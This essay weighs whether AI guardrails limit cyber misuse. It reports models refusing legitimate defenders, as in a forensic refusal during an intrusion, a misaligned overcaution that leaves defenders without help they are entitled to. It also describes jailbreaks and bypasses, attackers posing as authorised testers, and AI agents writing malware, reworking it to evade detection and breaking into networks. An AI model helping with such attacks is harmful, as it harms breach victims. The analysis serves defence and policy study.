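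Much of that effort is needed because most jailbreaks unlock only one kind of behaviour. An intruder who needs help at several stages must find several jailbreaks, or a universal one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Jailbreaking can also make the model less capable. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaks cut the model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks did less damage, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find ways to preserve more of the model's ability.

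Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues show in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* how a developer could turn this reasoning into an estimate. Testers try to defeat the guardrails and record how much effort it takes. The developer then puts that figure into a model of uplift to work out how much danger remains given the extra effort attackers need. If a jailbreak takes a week of skilled work and the AI would save the attacker two days, the jailbreak isn't worth it for a single attack. But if it takes 40 minutes, as Gambit's researchers reported for the Mexican attacker, that time is trivial compared with a campaign that lasted more than two months.

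Delay should therefore deter casual users most. Someone who is curious or mildly tempted may stop at the first refusal, whereas an intelligence service can assign staff to the problem and spread the effort over many operations. This expectation is reasonable, but the companies' documents don't include the number of users who gave up. The deterrent also weakens once a jailbreak becomes public, because others can copy it without repeating the discoverer's work. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring how easily someone can obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to use, as well as how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on.

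A delay can help defenders as well as discourage attackers. OpenAI expects powerful cyber capabilities to spread worldwide whatever it does, and wants to use the time until they do to equip defenders. On this reasoning, a guardrail that holds for six months is useful if software companies spend those months finding and repairing flaws. It is much less useful if verified access is so slow or narrow that defenders who need the model can't get it.

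### What a developer can see

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for misuse and change its defences afterwards, which it can't do with a model that someone has downloaded. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* bases its argument on this advantage. David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's biological programmes, wrote the article in September 2026 in response to Anthropic's report on misuse, and mainly had biology in mind.

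Stiefel's argument starts from attempts at misuse that Anthropic has documented. The company reported that it disrupted the activity in each case, strengthened its defences and shared intelligence where appropriate. Stiefel calls this the most encouraging part of the report and concludes that the risks it describes remain manageable "precisely because" companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards, detection and transparency. On this view, misuse is a reason to keep improving guardrails rather than give up on them or the technology.

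The evidence supports part of that conclusion, which is that a developer can discover serious operations and end their access to its model. It can't show what share of operations the developer discovers, because a report on disrupted cases includes only those that somebody noticed. Disruption can also come late. In one case Anthropic describes in the same report, criminals stole a victim's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, which would have made the activity harder to attribute.

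Anthropic reports one result that looks stronger. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the related Mythos models, and all the cyber cases in its report involved other Claude models. Effective guardrails would produce this result, but the period was short. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 1 July, so the public had the model for only about two of the roughly eight months the report covers. Attackers may also have been content with cheaper models that refused less, or may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

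The withdrawal in June shows how quickly a developer can repair a hosted model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code demonstrating an attack. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. By the end of the month, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

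In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier stressed that a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks had failed within days of release. Anthropic replied to such criticism that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. However, the episode is better evidence that Anthropic can fix problems quickly than that it can see misuse, because researchers revealed the problem and Anthropic did not discover it by monitoring its customers.

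A developer that expects to correct its mistakes can also release a model with strict guardrails and loosen them as it learns. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's later work to block fewer legitimate users. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, allowed some searching for software flaws.

### What three layers can stop

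A hypothetical example shows why developers put so much faith in combining measures. Suppose that a service has three layers, each of which stops 80% of harmful attempts, and that their failures are independent, meaning that an attempt's getting past one layer doesn't change its chances at the next. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 pass the first layer, 40 pass the second and 8 pass the third, so the three layers together stop 99.2%.

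Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts use a disguise that defeats all three layers. Each layer still stops 80% of the total, so it lets through those 100 and another 100 of the remaining 900. An undisguised attempt therefore has a one-in-nine chance of passing each layer, and only about one of the 900 passes all three. In total, about 101 attempts succeed, more than twelve times as many as before. In the worst case, every layer fails on the same attempts, so the second and third stop nothing that the first didn't.

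| How the layers fail | Attempts that succeed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 8 |
| One disguise, used in 100 attempts, defeats all three | About 101 |
| On exactly the same attempts | 200 |

Someone who tested each layer separately would measure 80% in all three situations. The argument for layered guardrails therefore assumes that different layers fail on different attempts, and only tests of the whole system can check this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to account for how well controls work in combination when they estimate the remaining risk.

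There is some evidence that safeguards fail independently. Anthropic found that its probes caught things its external classifiers missed, and vice versa. But probes and classifiers depend on the same conversation, so a convincing story about authorised testing could get past both, and past the model's refusal training. Account investigations are less likely to fail for the same reason, because they can draw on payment details, activity in other sessions and warnings from outside the company.

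Investigations also matter because they can stop attackers from trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 8%. Closing the account helps less if the attacker can easily open another, and one success may be enough if the same jailbreak keeps working.

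### What would count against this view

The strongest evidence against this case would be a low-effort universal jailbreak that defeated refusals, classifiers and probes together and kept working after the developer knew about it. It would show that the layers share a weakness and that companies fix flaws more slowly than they suggest. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though expert testers were still looking.

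The argument from visibility would also be weaker if outsiders repeatedly discovered large campaigns before the developers did. The Mexican breach, which Gambit's research brought to light, is some evidence of this, but one case can't show how often it happens.

AI might also help attackers more than guardrails hinder them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the groups to build new ones. In Anthropic's judgement, AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". If operations like this became common on closely monitored services, the delay that guardrails impose would be small compared with the time the models save.

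Outsiders have little of the information they would need to judge how well guardrails limit misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, and wide variation in how much developers disclose about safeguards and monitoring. It would be useful to know how long each banned account had been misusing a model before the company noticed. If that time fell from year to year without a matching rise in wrongful bans, the case that monitoring limits misuse would be considerably stronger.

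## The case that guardrails cannot carry the burden

People doubt that guardrails can limit misuse for several reasons, and someone can accept one and reject the rest. Some believe a model lacks the information to decide whom to help. Others accept that guardrails work on the services that have them, but think serious attackers will use a different service, or that the victim's own network is the better place for protection.

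The arguments also differ in whether they show that guardrails fail or that they are insufficient. A guardrail fails when it lets through a request it was meant to stop, which is a reason to repair or replace it. It is insufficient when it works as designed but the harm happens anyway, for example because the attacker switched to another model. That is a reason to add some other protection.

### Permission that a model cannot confirm

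Breaking into a computer system is generally lawful if the owner has agreed to it. Penetration testers do it for a living, and they can follow the same steps as an intruder. The owner's agreement exists outside the conversation with the model, usually in a contract. A human consultant who doubted a client's authority could call the company, but a chatbot usually has only the text of the conversation, and a false claim of permission can use exactly the same words as a true one.

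Suppose that 1,000 people send a model an identical message asking for help with testing a network, and that 990 of them have the owner's permission. The model has no basis for answering them differently, so it can either help everyone, including the ten intruders, or refuse everyone, including the 990 legitimate testers. A more intelligent model would face the same choice, because the message doesn't show who has permission.

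An attacker can gain a great deal from one false claim. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign posed as defensive testers. They delegated an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to Anthropic's agent, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and broke into a small number of their targets. Asking for evidence of authorisation, as Claude did in the Mexican breach, offers little protection, because a person who can invent a testing contract can also write a letter to support it.

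One reply is that real messages are seldom identical. For example, Claude objected when the Mexican attacker wanted to delete records of the activity. Such signs help against careless attackers, but a careful one can leave them out.

Verified access is a better reply, because the developer checks the user's identity and purpose before the conversation starts. But a verified penetration tester may not have been hired by the hospital they want to test, and a criminal who steals a verified user's account gets that user's privileges. A developer could also require proof that the tester is authorized to test each target, such as a code they must place on the target's network before an agent will act against it. An outsider would find this difficult to fake, but an intruder who already controlled a machine on the network might be able to place the code.

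The argument from permission therefore identifies a real failure, but only in guardrails that depend on the conversation. Refusals and classifiers cannot distinguish between two users who differ only in whether the target's owner has given permission. Checks on accounts and identities use other information, so their success depends on how well the company carries them out.

### Harmful work made of ordinary steps

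A thief who has a law firm's files might ask a model to translate the foreign letters, list the people named in them, group those people by client and rank the clients by the money involved. The thief could use the resulting list to decide whom to extort first, but a trainee at the firm could need the same four tasks done for an honest reason. The harm comes from how the thief got the files and what the thief does with the list, and neither has to appear in the requests.

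A thief who asks a model to analyze stolen data doesn't need to lie about permission, or even mention computer security. This is a harder problem than penetration testing, where the request to attack a network at least shows that permission matters. The reports that OpenAI's model wrote for the Mexican attacker, for example, were routine office work apart from the origin of the data. That attacker also split the steps between two companies' models, so neither developer could see the whole operation.

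Developers can respond by judging a customer's activity as a whole, as Anthropic did with the Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007. This works when enough of the operation takes place on one service, but it is much harder if the attacker spreads the work over several accounts and companies, or does the sensitive part on a downloaded model.

Another reply is that few intrusions consist entirely of ordinary steps. At some point the attacker has to get in, and a request for help with that is easier to recognise than a request for a summary. If a guardrail blocks that request and the attacker has no other way in, there will be no stolen files to sort. But such a guardrail doesn't stop someone who buys stolen data from another criminal, or someone who compiles dossiers like those on Asian religious figures, which involved no reported break-in.

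Checks on single exchanges fail here because a classifier could assess every request reasonably and still let the whole operation through. Account monitoring is more effective, but the argument shows that it captures only part of the activity, so it is insufficient against attackers who know how to divide their work.

### The safety penalty

An attacker needs only one capable model that will help. If nine of ten equally good models refuse to assist with intrusions, the attacker uses the tenth, and the guardrails on the other nine do nothing to stop them. A defender whose employer has approved only one of those nine still faces its refusals. If the tenth model is much worse than the others, the guardrails at least force the attacker to use an inferior tool.

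In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) makes this argument on behalf of defenders. He wrote the essay for Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence arm. Cisco sells security products and Talos offers incident-response services, so the essay's advice on how organisations should run their defences concerns a market in which his employer competes.

Bianco starts from the position of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network and responds to attacks. Most such teams can't afford to build or run a frontier model, so they rely on a few companies that provide one over the internet. The "safety penalty" is the friction that guardrails designed for the general public add to legitimate security work. A model might refuse to decipher a malicious program's disguised code, or to explain how a working attack exploits a flaw. The analyst then has to do the job by hand while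 the intruder may still be in the network.

The essay's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Bianco, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model for forensic help, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch because it works with such models every day, and that most organisations lack that expertise.

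This example involves the problems of both unequal burden and permission. Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own systems, so its right to do so was clear to everyone involved, but the model apparently did not recognize it.

Bianco thinks frontier models used to be far enough ahead to justify the inconvenience of their guardrails. By August 2026, according to the essay, the newest models had tighter guardrails and open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning. Defenders were therefore accepting restrictions "without getting a capability edge in return".

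The claim that the adversary bears "none of this penalty" is too strong. The Mexican attacker and the 2025 espionage group both used Claude, and the Mexican attacker persisted through repeated refusals. Some attackers evidently found restricted models useful enough to be worth the trouble. Others have moved to self-hosted models after bans, as Bianco says, but they may have lost some capability by switching.

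The joint British and American assessment of the open-weight Kimi K3, published a month before the essay, measured part of that loss. Woodward and Rogoyski report its results on 41 tasks that involved turning recent software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models reached it in about 20 tasks on average. An open model can therefore come close to the best closed models in general reasoning and still be far behind them in a particular attacking skill.

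That comparison doesn't fully answer Bianco, though. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which a defender with an ordinary account can't do. An unverified defender may therefore get little of the frontier models' advantage on the tasks where it is largest. Verified access could correct this, but a security team would need to have it before an emergency, because an approval that takes several days is of little use to people who have just found an intruder.

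Bianco's remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready, or to use a model that won't refuse. This makes the burden less unequal, since defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers. But they also need the hardware and staff to run them, which a small hospital or town council may lack.

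The essay accepts that guardrails make sense in ordinary business use, so it isn't a case for abolishing them. If a guardrail blocks an attacker who then switches to another model, it has still worked on its own service. The unequal-burden argument shows that guardrails are insufficient and that they hinder defenders. Whether they are still worthwhile depends on how often models refuse defenders and how much worse the attackers' substitutes are.

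### Protection at the target

Other critics would spend less effort on the model and more on the systems that attackers want to enter. Repairing a flaw prevents anyone from exploiting it, whether they use Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all, whereas each company's guardrails cover only its own service.

The reported attacks give this view considerable support. The campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses, and the Mexican attacker failed against some well-secured networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on defence, says in its 2026 annual review that even hackers linked to governments often use flaws that already have a fix. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that AI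 is exposing years of neglect and did not create these weaknesses.

#### What the NCSC advised

For most of 2026, British authorities advised organisations to take familiar security measures faster. The government's open letter to business leaders recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. These steps included Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme that covers protection against the most common attacks. In May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. He attributed the danger to AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns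 of looming ‘patch wave’*.

In June the NCSC joined its counterparts in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, in a statement to organisations' leaders. Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) recommends five actions, which the agencies describe as urgent but not new:

- Disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, and limit unnecessary access to the rest.
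- Install security updates faster, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
- Test plans for responding to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies also urge defenders to use AI themselves, for instance to find flaws earlier and monitor unusual behaviour. Martin reports that one British government pilot of this approach, planned to last four weeks, expanded into live government systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

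Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used agent frameworks originally designed for authorised testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. These frameworks worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC judged that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the agency warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

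These findings are good evidence about the attacks the NCSC knew of. Quiet attacks are less likely to be among them, so basic security may prevent a smaller share of all attacks.

The advice became more demanding on 1 December, when the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a trade site's account of the post, says the NCSC now wants organisations to repair internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. The agency also wants them to move many of those systems behind identity checks or private corporate networks, and plan to remove any they can't scan, update or monitor. It thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

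#### A well-defended network that models broke into

The December advice came after a test that weakens the claim that good basic security is enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, which models must attack from start to finish. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed an earlier range with weak defences. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional research company. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

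AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to KBY Technologies, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it completed, with a twelfth ending early because of a technical problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

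The range was easier to attack than a real company in some respects. It had no security staff to notice intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial internal access than the institute intended, although they had no login details. The NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British business networks, particularly those that don't meet its recommended standards.

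AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show how well those safeguards would have stopped an ordinary customer. But they make the question more important, because if the models can get through defences that follow much of the official advice, keeping that ability from attackers helps even careful organisations. The benefit may be short-lived, as the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

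The case for protecting targets has other limits. The people harmed by a breach often have no control over the system that failed. Mexican taxpayers, for example, can't update the tax authority's servers. Better network security also doesn't stop an operator from compiling a surveillance dossier from public sources. And organisations have had years to follow advice that agencies themselves describe as familiar, so it is optimistic to assume that all of them will follow it now.

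The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage in the long run because they own their networks and can change them, but only with investment and clear direction. In the near term, David Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, since automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

None of this shows that guardrails fail. The argument for securing targets shows that guardrails are a poor substitute for repairing known flaws, but Zero Energy suggests that they may still be useful after those repairs.

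### Decisions by developers, distributors and governments

Some choices that affect misuse have little to do with a model's refusals or a victim's network. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Belfer Center at Harvard, considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out what could have caused it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

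The paper's division of responsibility fits events in ordinary cybersecurity as well as terrorism. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's handling of its own test. OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails for that test, so they couldn't protect anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's release and neglect how organisations deploy and contain it.

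Distributors affect who can reach a model and who can trace its use. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's November warning sit between the developer and the attacker, so it is harder for the developer to know who is sending the requests. If the developer bans a reseller's account, the attacker may simply buy access from another reseller.

Governments can make defence harder or easier. American export controls in June 2026 cut off businesses and government users in allied countries from Anthropic's most advanced models without warning, including any who used them for defence. The British government, by contrast, plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Liability would give software makers a financial reason to remove flaws before attackers, with or without AI, find them.

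## How much AI helps an attacker with little technical skill

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report on misuse that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". If so, a criminal who pays for an AI subscription can now carry out attacks that used to take years to learn.

Experiments can measure how much AI helps unskilled attackers by comparing people with and without it, but only on practice targets. Known attacks on real targets provide no such comparison. The answer also depends on who counts as unskilled. Someone who has never written a program does, but some definitions also include a criminal who can run standard hacking tools but can't repair them.

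### Experiments with and without AI

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked on Capture the Flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Three sets of challenges formed complete attacks. The AI group used leading models of 2025 as chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

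AI made little measurable difference in the trial. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. But most estimates were not statistically significant, and the researchers describe the novices' larger gain as limited evidence. Chance can produce an 18-point gap in small groups. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, for example, the gap would be about seven people.

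AI helped the novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than simply improving their performance at every stage. Refusals reduced the benefit. Of all participants with AI, half met at least one refusal and about one in five needed three or more follow-up messages after being refused.

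A month later, RAND published a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete challenges that had defeated technically able people with chatbots and eight hours.

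No novices took part in this follow-up, so it shows how little guidance the agent needed but not how well a beginner would cope when something went wrong. Nobody was defending the targets, and in one case a model saved time by using another model's earlier progress in the target system. Because RAND changed both the models and how they were used, the comparison can't separate the benefit of an agent from that of a better model.

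Better models probably account for a good part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would manage tasks about three times as long after eight months and ten times as long after sixteen. The small effects in the trial, which tested chatbots from 2025, are therefore a poor guide to what a beginner can do at the end of 2026.

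*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with 40 people, matched in 20 pairs mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, which had an outer part that faced the internet and internal parts that outsiders couldn't reach directly. Experts then gave each proven security finding 1 to 8 points for severity.

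| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is strong evidence of uplift. However, these participants were not complete beginners. All 40 got into the outer part of the network, including those without AI. The best score came from a person working without AI, so the agent raised typical performance but did not bring everyone up to the level of the best tester. The researchers chose the agent's DeepSeek model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing, so refusals affected these results less than they affected RAND's.

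Yu and colleagues also let the agent attack the network alone. It scored 76, higher than the average for people who used it, but it never got into the internal network. People who used the agent intervened about 57 times each, nearly half the time to tell it what to do next. A single run by the agent alone is weak evidence, but it suggests that human direction mattered most after the easy findings ran out and someone had to choose among several uncertain ways forward. RAND's challenges required less of this judgement because each had a definite answer.

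Results from a hacking contest also suggest that AI can partly make up for a lack of skill. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human teams. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI-assisted team.

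Those teams were not randomly assigned, and people able to connect an agent to a contest may have been more capable to begin with. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, warns that beginners can lack the skill to direct an AI and the knowledge to check its output. The advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, the level at which the company expects mid-career people to work.

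### Skill and risk among banned accounts

Anthropic has records of what attackers chose to do with AI, whereas experiments measure what people can do with it when researchers ask them to, but the records lack a comparison group. Guru and colleagues selected 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, each with enough detail about the activity to match it to techniques in MITRE's catalogue.

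Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the impact that the attacker had or could have had. They added these parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. An inexperienced user who accidentally produced a dangerous program would still receive points, as would a criminal who wrote working malware but had not yet used it. They say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

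The proportion of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers saw more specialists building attack tools, but also more people of low and moderate skill using Claude inside networks they had already entered. They conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous activities without having to become more skilled.

Their main evidence about skill is its correlation with the rest of the score, calculated after removing technical skill so that it wouldn't correlate with itself. The correlation was r = 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about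 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

AI making skill less important would produce a weak correlation, but so could the way Anthropic found and chose the accounts. Beginners whose attempts failed would leave little activity to match to the catalogue, and experts who hid well might never be caught. If both groups are missing from the data, the remaining beginners look more dangerous than beginners generally are, and the remaining experts look less dangerous than experts generally are. The score also includes potential impact, so a beginner with an alarming plan may score close to an expert who carries one out.

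The type of access did not predict risk either. About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, and those who used only the chat interface, only the API or only a coding agent had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This seems to conflict with the jump in performance between RAND's two studies, but Anthropic scored how concerning the activity was, whereas RAND measured whether anyone solved the challenge.

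The rise from 33% to 56% also has several possible explanations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, since investigators who see more of an operation can find more dangerous activity in it. Newer models may also have done more in response to the same requests. The figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and the company chose the cases and designed the score. Other developers may attract different attackers, but finding out would require applying the same method to their users' accounts.

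The study is more useful as a description of what attackers use AI for. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to write malware, but only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most of these people used AI to write code in preparation for an attack, and only a small minority used it for the later work that used to require an experienced intruder.

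### Attackers with limited skills

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) contains some of the earliest cases that people cite as proof that AI can replace expertise. In one, a criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped break into networks, stole data and studied the victims' finances to set ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

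Anthropic presents this as a case of one person having the impact of a whole criminal team, which is a claim about labour as much as skill. The criminal had given the agent a standing file of preferred methods. This suggests some knowledge of hacking, although the criminal could have copied the file from someone else. Anthropic wrote that the attacks would have been "more difficult and time-consuming" to carry out by hand, which is a weaker claim than saying the criminal couldn't have carried them out without AI.

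The same report describes someone who sold AI-generated ransomware to other criminals as a service. Anthropic says that people with few technical skills have used AI to develop ransomware, which would previously have required years of training. AI does seem to have replaced expertise here, because a person who can't program can't write ransomware without help. But writing ransomware is only part of an attack. The buyers still have to get into a victim's network, and the fact that the program was for sale doesn't prove that it worked against a well-run organisation.

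Anthropic found that North Korean workers who fraudulently got remote jobs at technology companies also appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude. Earlier workers in such schemes had needed extensive training. This case involves fraud more than intrusion, but it is good evidence that AI can make up for missing programming skills well enough to satisfy an employer.

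#### The firewall campaign

Amazon's account of a campaign in early 2026 is more informative because it also records the attacker's failures. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

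The attackers looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. This was enough where the owner required no second proof of identity, so they did not need to exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software. From there they entered several organisations' internal networks and copied complete databases of login details. They also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before using ransomware.

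The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and decide what to do inside a victim's network. AWS says the number and variety of the tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The attackers had left their plans and programs unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which let Amazon's investigators study both the work and the people doing it.

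AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. They could run standard attack tools and automate routine work, but they struggled when conditions differed from the AI's plan and couldn't fix a failed attack. Their notes recorded repeated failures against systems that the owners had updated or closed off. When they met stronger defences, they usually moved on to an easier target.

The case shows that people with modest skills can use AI to attack on a large scale. It doesn't show how many of the 600 firewalls they would have broken into without AI, because Amazon has no comparable group that worked without it, and criminals were automating password guessing long before chatbots existed. Amazon attributes the attackers' advantage to efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical skill. Beginners can still do serious harm by breaking into 600 poorly protected devices, even if they can't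 break into well-protected ones.

### What a successful attack cost in the retail campaign

In September 2026, Gambit, which uncovered the Mexican breach, described a more automated operation. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs it from a server the operator used. The operator ran three open-source agent frameworks almost entirely unattended against hundreds of online retailers. The campaign was still running when Gambit published its interim report. The thefts Gambit could account for included at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies.

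The agents' attempts to break in cost roughly $25 each, whether or not they succeeded. The operator's own review of costs recorded an average of $25.46 over 101 completed scans, which look for a way in and may not find one. The cheapest target cost $3.13 and the most expensive $79.31. The article's title and Gambit's short summary of it, which says that the agents "compromised online retailers for about $25 each", can give the impression that this was the price of each successful break-in.

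Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies in some way. If each project targeted one company, about 26% succeeded. The two readings of the $25 figure then give very different costs.

| What $25.46 pays for | Cost of all 105 projects | Cost per attempt | Cost per compromised company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $2,673 | $25.46 | $99 |
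| One successful break-in | $687 | $6.55 | $25.46 |

The first row is closer to the evidence, but its $99 is an estimate. It uses the average price of a scan, and these projects may have cost more or less than that. Gambit's count of 27 successes is also a minimum, and a higher count would lower the cost per success.

The operator's total spending provides a rough check. An account balance showed $7,005.71 spent over four weeks, and the operator then continued for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume. Sela puts the probable total at $12,000 to $18,000. Divided among the 27 known victims from September, that is $444 to $667 each. This figure is certainly too high, because the total also paid for attacks that hit other companies in July and August.

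Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the ransoms in the 2025 extortion campaign, so the cost of AI is unlikely to deter this kind of attack, whether a success costs $25 or $99. But neither figure includes the operator's time or knowledge, which matter more in judging whether a beginner could do the same.

The operator typed 1,951 messages into the framework that coordinated the campaign over 260 sessions, or about seven or eight per session. Most were short instructions to start an attack or take a general next step, and the AI did most of the work. But many messages named a specific technical goal, and in some the operator expressed concern about whether the victim would notice a change. Someone with no experience would be less likely to know what to ask for.

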